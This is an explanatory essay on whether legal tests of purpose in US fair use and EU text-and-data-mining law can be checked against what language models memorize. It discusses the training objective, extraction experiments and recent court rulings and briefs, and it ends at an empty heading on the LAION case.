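# Can purpose-based legal tests be checked against what an AI model learned?

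## The legal tests and the parts of a language model

Copyright lets authors control the copying of their works but leaves everyone free to learn from them. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, strain that distinction because companies build them by copying very large numbers of books and articles and running a statistical procedure over the copies. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright, most of them about training. (Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor who used to represent AI companies in some of these cases; A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.) As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on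 AI Training*.

A judge in such a case may have to decide whether a model learned from a novel or stored it. Suppose the novel is *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the model is Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download. The model is a file of about seventy billion numbers. No page of the novel is visible in it, and even the people who build such models generally cannot identify the numbers that correspond to a given text. Many of the legal tests concern the purpose of the copying. Whether anything in the file is relevant to that purpose depends on exactly what the tests require and how the numbers got their values.

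### Fair use

In the United States the main defence to a claim of infringement is fair use, which Congress wrote into section 107 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* in 1976. The section opens with examples of purposes that may qualify, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. It then lists four factors that a court must consider:

- the purpose and character of the use, which takes in whether the use is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
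- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is beside the whole;
- what the use does to the work's potential market or its value.

Congress left the list of fair use factors open-ended on purpose. The House committee that reported the bill called fair use "an equitable rule of reason" for which no general definition is possible, and it did not want to freeze the doctrine "especially during a period of rapid technological change". A single measurement of a model could therefore inform at most one of the factors, so it could not decide a fair use case by itself.

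The purpose factor often decides the case. Courts consider whether the use is commercial, which the committee thought they should weigh without treating it as conclusive. They also consider whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Judges introduced the term "transformative", which does not appear in section 107. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, they have weighed how different the use is against how commercial it is.

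*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shows how a court applies a purpose-based test. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross, a startup, used material derived from the headnotes to develop an AI search tool for lawyers, and it admitted that the copying was commercial. The Delaware trial court found in 2025 that Ross's use had no further purpose or different character because Ross was building a research tool to compete with Westlaw, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.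 The ruling may have limited reach, since the judges made a point of noting that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and two California trial judges had held in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use.

In the Ross case, the court judged purpose by comparing two products and their customers, without considering the numbers inside Ross's tool.

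The other factors are easier to measure, though less so than they first appear. One is how much of the work was used. A company copies a whole novel to train a model on it, but a customer of the finished product may never see a line of the book, and one can defend either figure as the amount used. The market factor concerns sales and licences. Testing the product's output can help there by showing whether readers could get the book from the chatbot instead of buying it.

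### Ideas, expression and copies

Fair use matters only if someone has taken something that copyright protects. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems, methods of operation, concepts, principles and discoveries, however an author describes or illustrates them. Copyright protects the particular form in which the author expresses them. The House committee wrote that copyright "does not preclude others from using the ideas or information revealed" in a work. It also wrote that copyright protects a programmer's writing but not the methods that the program carries out. The model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is titled *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*. It also excludes facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory.

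A story about an orphan who discovers that he is a wizard is, at that level of generality, an idea, while the sentences in which J. K. Rowling told it are expression. Detailed plot, scenes and characters fall between the two, and courts decide case by case whether they are protected. The test for infringement is substantial similarity, not identical wording, so a program that looks for word-for-word matches detects only part of what the law protects.

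The definition of a copy also matters, because an author's basic right is to reproduce the work "in copies". Section 101 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known ..." and from which it can be perceived, reproduced or communicated, either directly or with "the aid of a machine or device". A work is fixed when its embodiment is stable enough to permit this for more than a transitory time.

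Congress chose this broad wording to get away from *White-Smith v. Apollo*, a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court held that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the tune punched into it, since nobody could read the tune off the paper. The House committee called the distinctions drawn in such cases artificial. It said a work may exist in words, numbers, notes or sounds, and in printed, punched or magnetic form, but it excluded what a computer's memory captures only for a moment.

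A file of numbers can therefore be a copy even if no one can read it without a computer, since the same is true of an ordinary e-book. The open question is whether the novel is *in* the numbers in the sense that section 101 requires. Lemley and Cooper found that, as of the summer of 2026, no US court had ruled on that for a language model. The statute's wording is of limited help. Lemley and Cooper point out that, under section 101, a work is "fixed" when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, that would mean a pirated book is not a copy. Courts have always ignored this problem, which is sensible, but it is hard to call that following the plain meaning of the text.

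### Text and data mining in the European Union

European law has a list of specific exceptions instead of a general fair use defence, and the one that matters most for AI training is for text and data mining. Article 2(2) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines this as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations.

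Two exceptions build on the definition. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works to which they have lawful access, for scientific research. Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For material on the public internet, that reservation must be machine-readable. Under Article 4, the miner may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires.

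The words "aimed at" make this a purpose test. A technique qualifies by its purpose, and the definition does not require the results to be free of the text that went in. In the definition, the aim belongs to the technique. This could mean the design of the procedure, which an engineer can describe in a formula. It could also mean the goal of the company that runs the procedure, since techniques have no goals apart from those of their users. A court would need different evidence for each reading, and understanding how different requires some knowledge of how training works.

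### How a language model works

A language model is a program for continuing text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a string of tokens, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, a model given "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon".

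The model's numbers, its weights, determine these probabilities. They start out more or less random. During training, a computer takes a stretch of text from the training data, has the model compute a probability for each token that really does come next, and then adjusts the weights slightly so that those probabilities rise. It repeats this an enormous number of times over an enormous amount of text. The quantity that the procedure drives down is the training objective, also called the loss:

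$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ in the text, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave the right token, given the tokens before it. If that probability was 0.5, the position adds about 0.69 to the sum, and if it was 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

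Weights can lower the loss a little on a great many sentences by encoding the pattern that a noun usually follows "barked at the", or lower it on a novel's first page by encoding that page's exact wording. The loss formula has no term that separates the two. It does not measure grammar, facts or style, and it includes no penalty for retaining a passage whole.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, though developers often train it further, for instance to turn it into a chatbot, and that changes the weights. The weights only provide probabilities for the next token, so producing text also requires a decoding procedure, which is a rule for picking that token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the token after "Harry" will sometimes be "Potter" and occasionally "Truman". The computer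 then adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again to get the next one. Greedy decoding produces the same text from the same prompt every time, at least on the same hardware and settings, while sampling can produce different text even though the weights are identical.

Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", which stops partway through the surname Dursley, and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. That token had a very high probability at every step, and after several steps the model had produced verbatim text from the first Harry Potter novel.

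The size of the probabilities matters more here than the match. Greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token even when its probability is low, so a match alone does not show how probable the passage is under the model. Sampling does, because the chance of drawing a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. If each token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.99, sampling will yield the entire passage about 60% of the time. If each has a probability of 0.5, it will do so about once in a quadrillion attempts, yet greedy decoding could print the same fifty tokens in both cases. Machine learning researchers say a model has memorized a specific training text when it assigns that text an unusually high probability. Whether a work memorized in this way is a copy under section 101 is currently disputed.

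Few people use a model on its own. ChatGPT and Claude are systems, products in which a company has combined a model with instructions, filters and often a search tool. A filter can block a passage that the model would otherwise produce. A search tool can fetch and display an article that was not in the training data.

### Three questions in one argument

Legal arguments about language models tend to mix up three questions: why people made the model, what its weights hold, and what the system outputs. The first question is about a company and its staff, and the evidence is in plans, emails, budgets and the product itself. Fair use's purpose factor and the European phrase "aimed at" both concern this question, at least when read as referring to the company's goal. The definition of a copy raises the second question, which has to be answered by experiments on the model. Users can see the system's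 outputs and a company can log them, and they bear on whether a particular answer infringes and on the harm to the market.

The lawsuit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 shows how easily a dispute can move between a model's weights, its outputs and its users' conduct. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles, which is a claim about weights. Its evidence came from outputs, long passages that ChatGPT had produced when given the openings of articles. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) recounts OpenAI's response that such prompting was "misuse" and "not typical or allowed user activity", which is a point about users' conduct. All of this could be true at once. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the inference, drawn by some of OpenAI's defenders, that the copying therefore happens only when somebody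 types the prompt. They argue that if a model has memorized an article, it did so in training, and the prompt only reveals it.

What a model memorizes can also differ between books it was trained on for the same purpose. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on the first Harry Potter book and on Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, with the same objective and, presumably, the same commercial reasons. When Lemley and Cooper prompted the model with the opening of each book, it produced near-verbatim text from Harry Potter, but for *Sandman Slim* it wrote a new story with some of Kadrey's characters. This does not prove that none of Kadrey's text is in the weights, since a different method might still extract some. But the weights encode the two books very differently. A court that inferred Meta's purpose from the Harry Potter result would have to explain why it did not infer the opposite from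 the *Sandman Slim* result.

Because purposes belong to people, checking a purpose-based test against a trained model requires a premise that connects facts about the model's weights to a conclusion about what someone was doing. The training objective does little to supply that premise, although it is the closest thing to a purpose that can be written as a formula. The objective is to predict the next token, and storing a passage serves it as well as learning from the passage does.

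Developers' choices offer a more promising way to connect measurements of a model to a legal test of purpose. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that the selection of training data and the way a company runs the training both affect how much a model memorizes. Passages that recur in the data are more likely to be memorized. If a developer knew its training data held a thousand copies of the same novel, could easily have removed the duplicates, and left them in, a high measured probability for the novel's text would be some evidence of what the developer was willing to have in its product. If the developer had removed the duplicates and tested for leftovers, the same measurement would look more like an accident. A court would therefore need the record of what people knew and did to distinguish the two cases. It would also need a rule that knowingly accepting a result counts as part of the purpose,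 which no experiment on the weights can supply.

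## The view that training is analysis

Defenders of AI training argue that authors control the copying of their books because a copy can bring their expression to a reader. If a company copies a book, runs a calculation over it and shows the text to nobody, no reader has received what the author sells. On this view, training is such a calculation, producing a description of how people use words, and the finished model writes its own sentences.

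Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has developed this idea, which he calls non-expressive use. In the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), written to advise a court in a case to which he is not a party, he argues that copying is fair use if it does not communicate an author's original expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market for the work. The principle predates chatbots, and Sag has written for more than fifteen years about technologies that must copy works to analyse them. Charlesworth (2025), a critic, cites a 2023 article in which he applied the principle to generative AI.

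Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey reached a similar conclusion in "Fair Learning". They argued that copying a work to get at its unprotected parts, such as facts and ideas, should normally be fair, and that the case for fair use is weaker when the copier wants the expression itself. This test and Sag's can lead to different results. Suppose a model memorized a novel but never output a line of it. Sag's test would favour the developer because no audience received the novel. Under Lemley and Casey's test, it would matter why the developer wanted the novel in the training data.

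University researchers found that language models improve when they train on larger and more varied collections of text, and companies later adopted the method. Some defenders also argue from this history that if the researchers' copying had a fair purpose, a company that copies for the same reason has that purpose too, and its profits are a separate consideration. This argument covers only the building of the model. A chatbot's answer that repeats a protected passage would be a different use and would need its own justification.

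### The earlier cases

Sag traces his principle through four appeals court decisions. In *Sega v. Accolade* (Ninth Circuit, 1992), Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's console. It bought Sega's game cartridges, copied their code and studied the copies to learn what a game needed to run on the console. The code contained protected expression, but the requirements were functional and therefore free to use. The public received Accolade's own games. The judges thought Accolade's fair use defence would probably succeed.

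In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (Fourth Circuit, 2009), the defendant ran Turnitin, a service that checks students' essays for plagiarism. It archived whole essays because it needed them to check later ones. Teachers saw a report on matching passages, and the public could not read the archive.

*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (Second Circuit, 2014) concerned a digital library that universities had built from scans of millions of books. Anyone could search the collection for a word and learn which pages it was on, but could not read those pages. The universities also supplied full texts to readers with print disabilities and kept copies in case of loss. The court allowed the full texts on other grounds, since readers with print disabilities did receive the authors' expression, so the search tool is the part of the case that supports Sag's view.

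Google went further in *Authors Guild v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2015), usually known as *Google Books*. It scanned millions of library books to make them searchable and showed users up to three excerpts, or "snippets", of about three lines each. By combining searches, the plaintiffs' experts could uncover as much as 16% of a book. The court still found fair use, because the pieces were scattered and Google's built-in limits kept the tool from replacing the book. It warned that a coherent block of 16% would raise "a very different question".

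The copiers in these cases took whole works, and Turnitin, the universities and Google all kept the copies. Defenders of AI training therefore have to show that the public does not receive the copies, but not that a model's weights are free of them. The precedents help defenders less with a model's ability to write books, because none of the four copiers had built a machine that could do that. Accolade came closest, since its games competed with Sega's.

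### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these cases to a chatbot in his *Order on Fair Use* (23 June 2025). The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors had sued Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Later it bought millions of printed ones, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept all the digital copies in a permanent central library, and engineers drew varying selections from it to train models.

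Alsup accepted the authors' evidence that Anthropic wanted their books for the expression in them. Claude's customers wanted it to write well, so the company valued well-written books. He also listed the copies that training involved: a working copy of each selected book, a cleaned copy, a tokenized copy, and a "compressed" copy inside the trained model.

Alsup only assumed that this last copy existed. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, so he had to resolve doubtful facts in the authors' favour. He therefore accepted, for the sake of argument, their claim that the models had memorized their works almost verbatim. The assumption did not change the result. He called the training use "spectacularly" transformative and wrote that if training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies were part of the same transformative use.

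Alsup's ruling for Anthropic depended on the authors not alleging that any infringing text had reached Claude's users. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public, which he compared to Google's limits on snippets. If users had seen infringing output, he wrote, the authors would have a different case. He accepted that Anthropic chose the books for their expression and assumed that its models retained them, so his ruling does not establish that training only extracts patterns, though companies often cite *Bartz* for that claim. The ruling supports Sag's test, which concerns the audience, but Alsup did not examine what the weights contain.

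The authors had argued that using books to train Claude was like using them to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup replied that nobody can charge readers each time they recall a book from memory or draw on it in their own writing. He thought that someone who read and memorized all the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their best styles would not infringe. The authors also feared that models would produce an explosion of competing works. Alsup compared this to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

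The comparison with human reading is persuasive for style and ideas, which nobody owns. It is weaker for memorization, because the law has never treated a person's memory of a book as a copy, while a computer file can be one.

Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use from training, and not a fair one, because Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them. He read the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision to mean that courts determine purpose objectively, from what the copier did with the work, and consider what the copier thought only as evidence of that. The parties settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, which covered only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. No appeals court has reviewed what Alsup said about training.

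### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the AI company, in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Thirteen authors, among them Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. When negotiations proved difficult, it took books from pirate libraries instead, including at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

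Chhabria saw "no serious question" that Meta's use was highly transformative under the purpose factor. People use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write skits, whereas they read books for entertainment or education. The court compared two products, as in the Ross case, but here the comparison favoured the company that copied.

Chhabria had some measurements of the models' outputs. Meta had trained its models further to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text, and its expert then tried to get around that training with prompts designed to draw out training data. No model produced more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got the Llama model most prone to reproducing text to produce 50 tokens in 60% of tests. Chhabria describes these tokens as words and punctuation marks, and in places as words. If the experts used the models' own tokens, which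 split some words into pieces, the passages were somewhat shorter than 50 words.

The figure is the most that the experts obtained in their tests, not a limit Meta set, and it covers thirteen authors' books. It can't be extended to every book in the training data, because Lemley and Cooper extracted much of the first Harry Potter novel from a Llama model.

Law professors who supported the plaintiffs had argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading one, so Meta's purpose was the same as any reader's. Chhabria disagreed because people do not read a book by guessing missing words billions of times. The comparison has been used for an AI company in one case and against one in the other, which is a reason to be wary of it.

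Chhabria objected to Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren for a different reason. Teaching children to write, he said, is "not remotely like" making a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He thought Alsup had used a poor analogy to dismiss market harm, the most important of the four fair use factors. This objection would hold even if training extracted only statistics, because it concerns how much people produce with the model afterwards.

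#### Whether statistics about words are non-expressive

Meta had relied on *Sega* and *Google Books* to argue that it copied the books only for their functional elements. Chhabria rejected this under the second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work. Meta had described training as collecting statistics about word order, word choice, grammar and syntax. He answered that these are how people express their ideas, and that the relationships may be statistical but are the product of creative expression. He also distinguished *Google Books* on the ground that Google's search tool would work equally well on books full of gibberish, while a language model needs good writing to produce good writing.

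Chhabria claims that a model's quality depends on the quality of the expression it is trained on, and that the model takes expression from the books. Both cases contained evidence for the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. A linguist who studies comma placement needs well-punctuated novels, but ends up with facts about commas. Statistics that hold across millions of books, such as how often an adjective precedes a noun, belong to no author. Chhabria's argument is stronger for statistics specific enough to identify one author's sentences. A model can encode both kinds, and he had no measurement that would separate them. He also thought the second factor mattered little overall.

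#### Market dilution

Chhabria described three ways in which training could harm the market for a book. The model could output the authors' text, but the tests had ruled this out for these plaintiffs. Unlicensed training could cost authors licence fees, but he rejected this argument as circular, since every fair use costs the owner a possible fee for that use. The third, which he called market dilution, is that people could use the model to produce a flood of new works that take sales from human authors without infringing anyone's copyright. He doubted that this would hurt Agatha Christie but thought it could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

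The US Copyright Office had endorsed a version of this theory the month before. According to Chhabria, a plaintiff who relies on it has to compare the market with one in which developers train models without copyrighted books, not one without language models. He wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they would compete with these authors' books, how many sales they would take, and how much of that was due to training on copyrighted work.

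The plaintiffs did not mention dilution in their complaint and offered no evidence on sales. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books. Meta therefore won, although Chhabria wrote that training without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. He limited the ruling to the thirteen authors. His remarks on dilution were therefore a prediction about other cases, not the basis for this ruling.

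Dilution does not depend on memorization, since a model that had memorized nothing could flood the romance market as easily as one that had memorized a thousand romances. If other courts adopt the dilution theory, defenders of the analysis view could lose even if they are right about what training extracts.

### The case against OpenAI

A larger group of cases in New York is now testing this view. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen suits against OpenAI, several of which also name Microsoft, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and other news publishers. Manhattan is in the Second Circuit, so Stein must follow *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* but not *Sega*, *iParadigms* or the two California rulings.

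OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September against the book authors, sets out the analysis view from a defendant's perspective. OpenAI argues that the purpose of training was to distil statistical patterns that represent linguistic rules, general concepts and facts, none of which copyright protects. It offers as evidence research papers it published years before the lawsuit, its employees' testimony and its own way of grading models. OpenAI judges a model mainly by its errors on text held back from training. It compares the training text to a practice exam and the held-back text to the real one.

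The grading method is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but it does little to show that the model stored nothing. A model can predict unseen text well and still have memorized some of the text it trained on.

OpenAI also describes how it tries to prevent regurgitation. By 2019 it had begun removing duplicate passages from its training data, and it later removed near-duplicates too. It trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it filters outputs against passages that its tests found the models likely to repeat. These measures support its account of its purpose, since a company that wanted to republish novels would have little reason to take them. The filter is also evidence that the models had memorized some passages.

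The book authors filed their own motion, the Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), a day after OpenAI's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) supports OpenAI, and Sag notes that much of the statement's argument follows the non-expressive use principle.

Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Copyright Alliance (2026), an organization of creators, argues that the decisions on book search and reverse engineering do not apply to AI training. The Wikimedia Foundation supports neither side. It thinks that training the model was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,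 against New York Times*). Stein had not ruled as of 11 November 2026.

#### Outputs under realistic conditions

Sag's brief, filed in the same case and also formally supporting neither party, argues that a court should judge whether training is transformative by what models output under realistic conditions. In his summary, *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag writes that researchers still cannot say exactly how much models memorize. He thinks the share is small, though even 0.001% of trillions of tokens is a large number. (For one trillion tokens, it is ten million, the length of several dozen novels.) He considers the amount mostly irrelevant to fair use, which he thinks depends on whether models ordinarily reproduce protected expression, not on whether a determined researcher can extract fragments of it.

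The proposal has a sound basis in *Google Books*, where the court was concerned with what the public could actually see. It would also give judges evidence they can check, because companies keep logs. But someone has to decide which conditions are realistic. OpenAI runs its models on its own computers, behind its own filter. Anyone can download Llama and run it with other settings, or train it further to undo Meta's precautions, so there is no log of its ordinary use. The two California judges also used different standards. Alsup considered what reached Claude's users, while Chhabria relied on aggressive tests designed to make Llama misbehave.

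Under a standard of ordinary use, experiments on a model's weights also count for little as evidence of purpose, whatever they find. If an extraction experiment recovered half a novel from a model, the developer could reply under Sag's test that no customer would ever run such an experiment. The result would still matter to whether the model contains a copy.

### Which claims experiments can test

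Some statements in these briefs are claims about the physical world. OpenAI writes that its model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". A few pages later it explains that a model may memorize a book passage that hundreds of sources quote, and that nothing in pretraining lets the model distinguish such a passage from a common idiom. If the second statement is right, the first cannot be true of every excerpt. OpenAI can defend the quantitative claim that its models store few passages, mostly popular ones. Researchers can test that claim by measuring the probabilities that a model gives to particular texts.

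OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is rare in use is easier to check. Its expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages from the plaintiffs' books in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That count reflects the finished product, including its refusals and filter, so the underlying model could still have memorized a great deal. The count also excludes text that reuses a protected plot or character in new words.

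Sag's claim that a single work typically has a microscopic influence on the model is also testable in principle. But the claim covers only typical works, and lawsuits are about particular books. One much-copied book can have a large influence on a few outputs even if the average influence across trillions of tokens is tiny.

Chhabria's claim that models depend on good writing can also be tested by experiment. A developer can train one model with books and another without them, then compare the results. Anthropic did something close to this when it tested the effect of using more, fewer or different books. Testing for market dilution would require both that comparison and sales figures.

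Other claims in the argument are legal, and no measurement will settle them. Judges have to decide whether copying that no reader sees takes anything that belongs to the author, whether statistics about word order stop being protected once they come from enough books, and whether sales an author loses to lawful new books count as harm. The phrase "non-expressive use" can blur the difference between legal and measurable claims because it sounds like a description of what a computer does, but Sag defines it by who receives the text. A developer could store every word of a novel and still meet that definition, provided the novel never reached a new audience.

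## The view that training takes the expression itself

Critics of AI training focus on what the model has to do during training, before anyone uses it. Copyright protects an author's choice and arrangement of words. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the author's next word more likely at every position in a book. On this view, the developer has used exactly what the author owns, whether or not the model ever reproduces the book.

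The mathematics of the training objective sharpens the point. Since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the sum inside the loss is the logarithm of that product:

$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Lowering the loss on a novel therefore means raising the probability that the model would write that novel word for word. Giving a high probability to a good paraphrase does not lower the loss. If the author wrote "crimson" and the model gave "red" a probability of 0.6 and "crimson" a probability of 0.01, the loss at that position is about 4.6, even if the difference barely affects the meaning.

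Benjamin Sobel, a legal scholar, raised the problem in 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis*, when language models could barely write a coherent paragraph. A program that learns to recognise faces from photographs needs the shapes of faces, which no photographer owns, but one that learns to write prose from novels needs the novelists' own expression. Sobel called the second kind "expressive machine learning" and concluded that fair use might not cover it. He saw risks either way, since refusing the defence might stop research or drive it abroad, while allowing it might let software displace the authors whose work had made it possible.

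Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, argues that AI companies copy books and articles for their expressive content, and that the older decisions on search tools and reverse engineering do not help them.

Sobel's distinction, unlike the argument from the loss, depends on what the program will do. A company that wants a language model only to sort spam may train it on the same novels with the same formula.

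### The Copyright Office's report

The most official statement of this view is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025 as a "pre-publication version". Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* reports that the release came less than 24 hours before the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. The Copyright Office's report does not bind any court.

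Many companies had told the Office that training is inherently transformative because its purpose is not expressive. Meta, for example, said that training identifies language patterns across a broad body of content and does not extract protectable expression. The Office disagreed, reasoning that language models absorb how authors select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". It added that developers of image models choose attractive pictures because they want attractive output. It concluded that nobody can fairly call training non-expressive when people then use the model to generate expressive content.

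This view is partly a factual claim about what models absorb, and the evidence for that claim is indirect. As the Office noted, Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The longest of these could hold an entire novel of ordinary length, which shows how much of a book's structure was available to the model at once, but not how much the model kept.

The Office did not conclude that training is always unfair. It thought that training a general model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, to a degree that depends on what the model can do and how its owner deploys it. It described a spectrum:

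- At the favourable end are models for research, or for a closed system with a task that does not replace the works, such as a language model that moderates social media posts.
- In the middle are models that developers train on one type of work to make more for the same audience, such as a music generator trained on recordings. The Office considered these modestly transformative at best.
- At the unfavourable end are models that produce close copies, such as an image model that a developer trains further on a popular animated series so that it can draw the characters.

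A company can move a model along this spectrum without changing its weights. The same model could moderate posts or write romances, and an examiner who had only the model file could not tell which use the company had chosen.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized the spectrum on this ground in a reply that Techdirt also published as *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*. It accused the Office of conflating training a model with using it later. The group argued that training makes a new thing with its own purpose, and that a court should consider that purpose, not whether some eventual use might reduce demand for a book.

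The Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision gave the Office some support. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and decades later his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court judged only the licensing and found that it served substantially the same purpose as the photograph. The same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so the Office inferred that initial training, later training and the retrieval of articles to answer a question each need their own analysis. But that inference helps the foundation's critics and the Electronic Frontier Foundation about equally, because the purpose of initial training still has to be determined. A company usually trains before it knows all the products it will build, so a test that depended on those products would leave the lawfulness of the copying unsettled for years.

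### The publishers in the OpenAI case

In the New York litigation, the Copyright Alliance bases its case mainly on *Warhol*. It argues that training serves no transformative purpose and that the decision significantly undermines the older fair use cases on which OpenAI and Microsoft rely. It also points to a working market in licences for training, such as the deals between *The New York Times* and Amazon, and between OpenAI and the German publisher Axel Springer. A licence shows that a text is worth paying for, but not which part of it the buyer wanted, since a news archive is valuable for its facts as well as its sentences.

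The news publishers filed their own opposition on 23 October 2026. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their argument that copying articles to train models, and to supply a chatbot with material for its answers, has the same purpose as the original articles, which is to deliver news to readers. This argument fits the chatbot's news answers well but fits training less well, since a model with fixed weights contains no information about events after its training.

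The publishers also argue that the companies had no justification for the copying because, according to the publishers, the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalize. If the developer's goal was general ability, as the defence argues, and the articles were unnecessary for that, the goal cannot explain why the company took them. But if a model would have been about as capable without the articles, it is harder for the publishers to argue that its abilities come from their expression. They can hold both positions only by basing their case on the copying rather than on what the model gained from it.

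### The European version of the argument

One question in European law is whether training counts as text and data mining, as the 2019 directive defines it. In a 2024 study, *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle*, Tim Dornis, a law professor in Hannover, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist in Magdeburg, argued that generative training does not. They say that mining extracts the meaning of works, such as facts and trends, which nobody owns. Generative training, they argue, also takes what they call syntactic information: the choice and order of words in a text, or the lines and colours in a picture. Copyright protects this form, so they conclude that the mining exception does not cover generative training. They add that the legislators of 2019 did not have generative models in mind.

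The directive's wording makes this conclusion hard to reach. Article 4 exists to permit copying, and anyone who copies a work to mine it copies its form along with its meaning. The definition also covers patterns without limiting what kind. Scholars were mining texts for style long before chatbots existed, for instance by counting the most common small words in a disputed play to work out who wrote it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting the opt-outs that rightholders make under Article 4, which would be odd if Article 4 never applied to training.

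Dornis and Stober's argument is stronger on the definition's phrase "in order to generate information". Counting the words in a play produces a statement about the play, while training produces a machine that can write more plays. Whether such a machine is "information" depends on how broadly one reads that word. Jakub Wyczik reads it broadly in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (2025), arguing that copying data while developing an algorithm that estimates probabilities fits the definition, and that any memorization is an unintended error. A Munich court took a middle course in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case over song lyrics. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), it held that the exception covers training but not memorization.

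#### The LAION case

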